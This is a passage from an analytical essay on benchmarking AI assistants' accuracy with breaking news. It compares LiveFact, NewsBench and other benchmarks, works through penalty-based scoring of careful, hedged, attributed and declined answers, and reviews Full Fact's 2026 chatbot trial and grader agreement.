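People who know how the story ended will struggle to judge fairly what the early evidence supported. The evidence graders should therefore work only from the saved pages and, if possible, finish before the facts settle. A different group can add the final grades later, but should date them because the answers may still change. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) reports that between 24% and 64% of the time-sensitive items in the older benchmarks it examined were out of date by July 2025. The World Trade Center death toll took far longer than a week to settle, so researchers should recheck some answer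 keys after a year.

LiveFact already grades claims both ways. Xu and colleagues collected 737 news events from November 2025 and 4,392 claims about them. They had models label each claim real, fake or ambiguous, using evidence from up to three days before the headline, up to the day itself, or up to three days after it. Human reviewers decided which label the evidence supported at each point, and the benchmark also has a label for the final truth.

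With evidence from three days before the headline, GPT-5.2 matched the final truth on 48% of claims and the label that the evidence supported on 81%. The higher score does not necessarily show good judgment, because 84% of the correct labels at that point were "ambiguous", and a program that always gave that answer would have beaten all 18 models. Xu and colleagues recognize this problem and also report a score that weights the three labels equally. They nevertheless describe Llama 3.1 8B as aware of uncertainty because it did much better on the evidence-based labels. But it got only half the claims right when the evidence was nearly complete, so it may just have answered "ambiguous" often. Any test that rewards doubt also has to measure how often a system doubts claims that the evidence has settled.

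LiveFact's time steps are too coarse for breaking news. On the day of the headline, only about 125 claims were still unsettled, apart from about 1,470 that were meant to stay ambiguous permanently. Nearly all the claims that would be settled had been settled by the end of that day, so a test of early reports would have to divide that day into shorter steps.

### A measure for each approach

Each approach has a different goal, so each needs its own measure. But researchers should apply every measure to every answer, because each approach will come out best if it is judged only by its own measure.

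Testing how well an assistant declines requires two error rates: how often it withholds a claim that has enough evidence, and how often it asserts one that doesn't. With a threshold t of 0.75, the claim that at least 4 people have died passes at 90 minutes, while "7 dead", "two gunmen" and the accusation against the named man all fail. The careful refusal asserts none of the three failing claims, but it also withholds the claim that at least 4 people died. Both rates are needed because an assistant that refused everything would never assert an unsupported claim.

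Stated uncertainty can be tested by measuring calibration, which the Brier score partly captures for yes-or-no claims. A question like "Who did it?" has no fixed list of answers, so it needs a different score. Chandak and colleagues ask the model for its best answer and its confidence q. A right answer scores 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one scores −q². As with the Brier score, a model gets the best expected score by stating its true confidence.

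But this rule would work badly for accusations. An assistant with 10% confidence in a name expects to gain 0.1 × 0.19 − 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.01 points by giving it. The expected gain is tiny but never negative, so the rule always rewards naming somebody. Graders should score accusations separately, with a high penalty for a wrong name.

Scores for confidence can also reward gambling, as Paleka and colleagues point out for forecasting. If ten claims about the station depend on whether there was one gunman or two, an assistant that commits to one version will get all ten right or all ten wrong. With few events and many competing models, the top-ranked model will probably be one that gambled and got lucky.

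To test the approach of reporting who says what, evaluators should measure how often the answer credits the original speaker. They have to trace every claim through the saved pages, for example from five articles back to one witness, and record when the witness spoke and how they knew. The quality of the cited outlets is a poor substitute for this measure. NewsBench scores sources by their type and whether a state controls them. Claude had the highest average source score, 81.5 out of 100, but only 59% of its answers were free of false claims. ChatGPT averaged 74.3 for its sources, and 91% of its answers were free of false claims. The source score also doesn't yet check for invented sources, so it doesn't show whether the outlet published the claim.

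Direct answers can be tested by checking whether the assistant found the decisive page when one existed, such as a police statement on the number of gunmen. A log of its searches would show whether it failed to find the page or misread it. In *RealTime QA*, Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2022) did a version of this by hand for an early GPT-3 system and traced 34% of its answers to retrieval errors and 13% to reading errors. When no decisive page exists yet, the best result is for the assistant to say so.

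### Scoring the station answers

The four careful answers to the station question can illustrate such a test. The chances below are invented, and all but the last appeared earlier: 90% that at least 4 people have died, 70% that the toll will exceed 4 by the next day, 20% that it is at least 7, and 5% that the named man did it.

A plain statement earns 1 point if true and loses 3 if false, the penalty for t = 0.75. A hedged or attributed statement earns 0.7 if true and loses 1.2 if false. That loss is 40% of the full penalty, because first-person hedges removed roughly 60% of the harm in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. Nobody has measured that reduction for attribution, so using the same figure for it is a guess. A claim that the answer withholds or leaves open scores 0.

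The direct answer says plainly that at least 4 people are dead, which scores 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.60 given the evidence. The uncertain answer hedges the same claim, which scores 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.51, and adds that the toll will probably rise, which scores 0.7 × 0.7 − 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.13. The table leaves out the correct statement that police haven't identified an attacker, because all four answers include it and it adds the same amount to each score. The last row shows the careless direct answer, which gives the toll as 7 and names the man.

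| Answer at 90 minutes, t = 0.75 | Score on the evidence then | Score on the settled facts |
|---|---|---|
| Declining | 0 | 0 |
| Stating uncertainty | 0.64 | 1.4 |
| Reporting who says what | 0.51 | 0.7 |
| Answering directly, with care | 0.60 | 1.0 |
| Answering directly, carelessly | −5.0 | −6.0 |

The careless answer is so far behind that no reasonable choice of numbers would let it catch up with the others. Among the careful answers, the uncertain one leads narrowly on the evidence, but a slightly higher penalty changes the order.

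| Penalty for a false statement | t | Declining | Stating uncertainty | Who says what | Direct, with care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | **0.96** | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0 | **0.64** | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.32 | **0.43** | 0.40 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.32 | **0.27** | 0 |
| 19 | 0.95 | **0** | −1.92 | −0.13 | −1.00 |

With a penalty of 5, the three answers that give a toll rank in reverse order, and with a penalty of 19, declining to answer ranks first. Anyone who publishes a single ranking has therefore chosen a penalty, even if only implicitly.

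Only the grades against the evidence show how risky each answer was. None of the careful answers turned out to contain a false statement, so raising the penalty doesn't change their scores against the settled facts, in the right-hand column of the first table.

The uncertain answer's score falls so steeply because its forecast that the toll will rise has a 30% chance of being wrong. A wrong forecast like this does very little harm, so a real test should set a separate penalty for each claim. For a death toll, the penalty would be near 1, where stating uncertainty ranks first and declining to answer last.

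The attributed answer is weak in a different way, because its score depends on how readers interpret it. It says that five outlets report two gunmen and all quote the same witness, and the table counts this as leaving the matter open. If readers take it as a hedged claim that there were two gunmen, with a 56% chance of being true, the score at t = 0.75 drops from 0.51 to 0.37. Only an experiment with readers can show which way to count it.

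### Full Fact's trial

In a 2026 trial, Full Fact put questions to chatbots before and after each fact-check. The trial is the closest test so far to a replay on live claims. Full Fact's reporters found 39 major errors in the first five months, most of them before the fact-check was published.

A test that marks only the main answer would miss some of those errors. When the reporters asked whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London, Sadiq Khan, over the city's priorities, a Gemini model correctly said there were no such reports. It then falsely added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, and linked to the kind of fake news articles that Full Fact often debunks. In a few other cases, a model dismissed something real as fake. Gemini 3.1 Pro said real footage of a 2020 market fire was AI-generated, and repeated this after the fact-check appeared.

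The trial didn't freeze the pages the models could read, so a better answer the second time could come from Full Fact's new article, from other reporting, or from a change to the model in between. The article is a convincing explanation where the model cited it. In the other cases, a replay could show whether the fact-check made the difference by giving the same model the same pages with and without it.

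The LiveNewsBench results support OpenAI's and Google's objection that Full Fact had tested programming interfaces instead of consumer products. Changing the search system moved the same model's score by 16 points in one case and 42 in the other. But the score can move in either direction, so the consumer products would not necessarily have done better. Full Fact says it can't tell which version of a model people get in an app, and it didn't specify the exact model for ChatGPT and Grok. Only the companies can fix that, by showing the version in the app.

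Full Fact is developing its own benchmark. It argues that no independent body systematically checks, in the public interest, whether AI services are accurate, transparent, timely, consistent and responsible.

### When graders disagree

Graders agree well when they compare an answer with a short, fixed key. Two of FreshQA's creators agreed on 99% of answers when they judged only the main point, and on 96% when any false detail counted. In LiveNewsBench, an outside researcher agreed with the original annotator on 92% of decisions about whether a question was good enough to keep. Suzgun and colleagues used three AI models to mark free-form answers, and all three agreed 95% of the time.

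Experts agree much less on whether a claim in a news answer is true than on the type of source or political neutrality. NewsBench measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance would produce. Alpha was 0.39 for the truth of a claim, 0.83 for the type of source, and 0.72 for political neutrality. Most of the disagreement about truth was over how strictly to apply the standard. One claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem, and experts could reasonably differ on how many states count as "most".

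Claims about an attack are often concrete, but graders can still disagree about what the evidence supported at 90 minutes. One may accept a single hospital source, while another may want two. Researchers should have several people grade each claim and publish how much the graders disagree. If half of them think the evidence was good enough, the assistant shouldn't lose many points whether or not it made the claim.

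An AI grader can help find the hard cases. Senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims that NewsBench's AI judge had labeled false and the experts had labeled true. In 60% of them, the judge was right or the claim was ambiguous.

### Products that change during the test

Companies can change a chatbot's search index, ranking or safety filters without changing the model's name. Suzgun and colleagues ran all their chatbots at the same time so that each faced the same web, but they warn that their results describe only two weeks in February 2026.

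A replay with frozen pages is much easier to repeat, since other researchers can rerun it a year later on the same material. But it doesn't test whether the assistant decides to search, and ChatGPT appears to have failed at that step after the capture of Maduro. Researchers would therefore also need to test the consumer apps live during each event and record the date and time of every answer. Asking a few unrelated control questions every day would help them detect changes in the product. If the answers about the shooting and the answers to the control questions improve on the same evening, a software update may explain both.

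### What the existing benchmarks measure

Disaster researchers have worked on a similar problem. For three years from 2013, the US government's Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) ran a task in which systems had to pick out new and relevant sentences as an event unfolded. According to *Automatic text summarization* (2019), one aim of the task was to model how reliable information is as the collection of documents changes.

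CrisisFACTS, a later TREC task, came out of a project that had only classified tweets. Buntain's paper introducing the task describes a 2022 pilot in which systems had to summarise a disaster from several streams of information. According to *DQNC2S* (2024), the material covered eight wildfires, hurricanes and floods between 2017 and 2020, with time-stamped news and social media posts and about 50 questions per event that emergency workers might ask. This material would be excellent for a replay. But the manual scores in NIST's *CrisisFACTs Track results* measure how much a summary covers and how much it repeats itself, so a summary that included a false rumour could still score well if the rumour was in the material that assessors expected.

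Newer question-answering benchmarks mostly avoid unsettled facts on purpose. Kasai and colleagues take about 30 questions a week from news quizzes, whose writers choose questions with known answers. Vu and colleagues left out questions whose answers were likely to change more than once a week. Zhang and colleagues also excluded answers that might change, but say they are working on a version that follows questions as events unfold. These choices are reasonable because a stable answer key lets graders agree closely, but they also remove nearly everything that makes the first hours of a breaking story difficult.

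| Benchmark | What the system does | Evidence it can use | What graders score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealTimeQA | Answers weekly news quizzes | The web that week | Right or wrong |
| FreshQA | Answers 600 questions about facts that may change | The model's memory, or the web at the time of the test | Right or wrong, and any false details |
| CrisisFACTS | Summarises a disaster day by day | Posts and news from each day | Coverage and repetition |
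| LiveNewsBench | Searches for facts about recent events | The web at the time of the test | Right or wrong |
| NewsBench | Answers political questions freely | The web on the day of the answer | Truth of each claim, type of source, neutrality |
| LiveFact | Labels claims real, fake or ambiguous | Three cutoffs, three days apart | Final truth, and what the evidence supported |

Two other recent benchmarks cover part of the gap. *Towards Real-Time Fake News Detection under Evidence Scarcity* (2025) collects 3,487 articles about fast-moving events with little supporting evidence, but uses them to test whether a system can spot fake news. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) presents 1,913 claims from AI answers in Japanese, each with a verdict as of a stated date. That date is when the researchers gathered the evidence, so the benchmark can't show how a verdict should have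 changed from one day to the next.

NewsBench and LiveFact together have most of the parts this test needs. NewsBench splits free-form answers into claims, and LiveFact supplies evidence in fixed stages and gives each claim two grades. A full test would give an assistant only the pages available at set hours of the first day, let it answer in its own words, and grade every claim against both the evidence at that hour and the settled facts. None of these benchmarks does all of this. They also don't count the well-supported claims that an answer withheld, so their scores don't distinguish a careful refusal from an unhelpful one.
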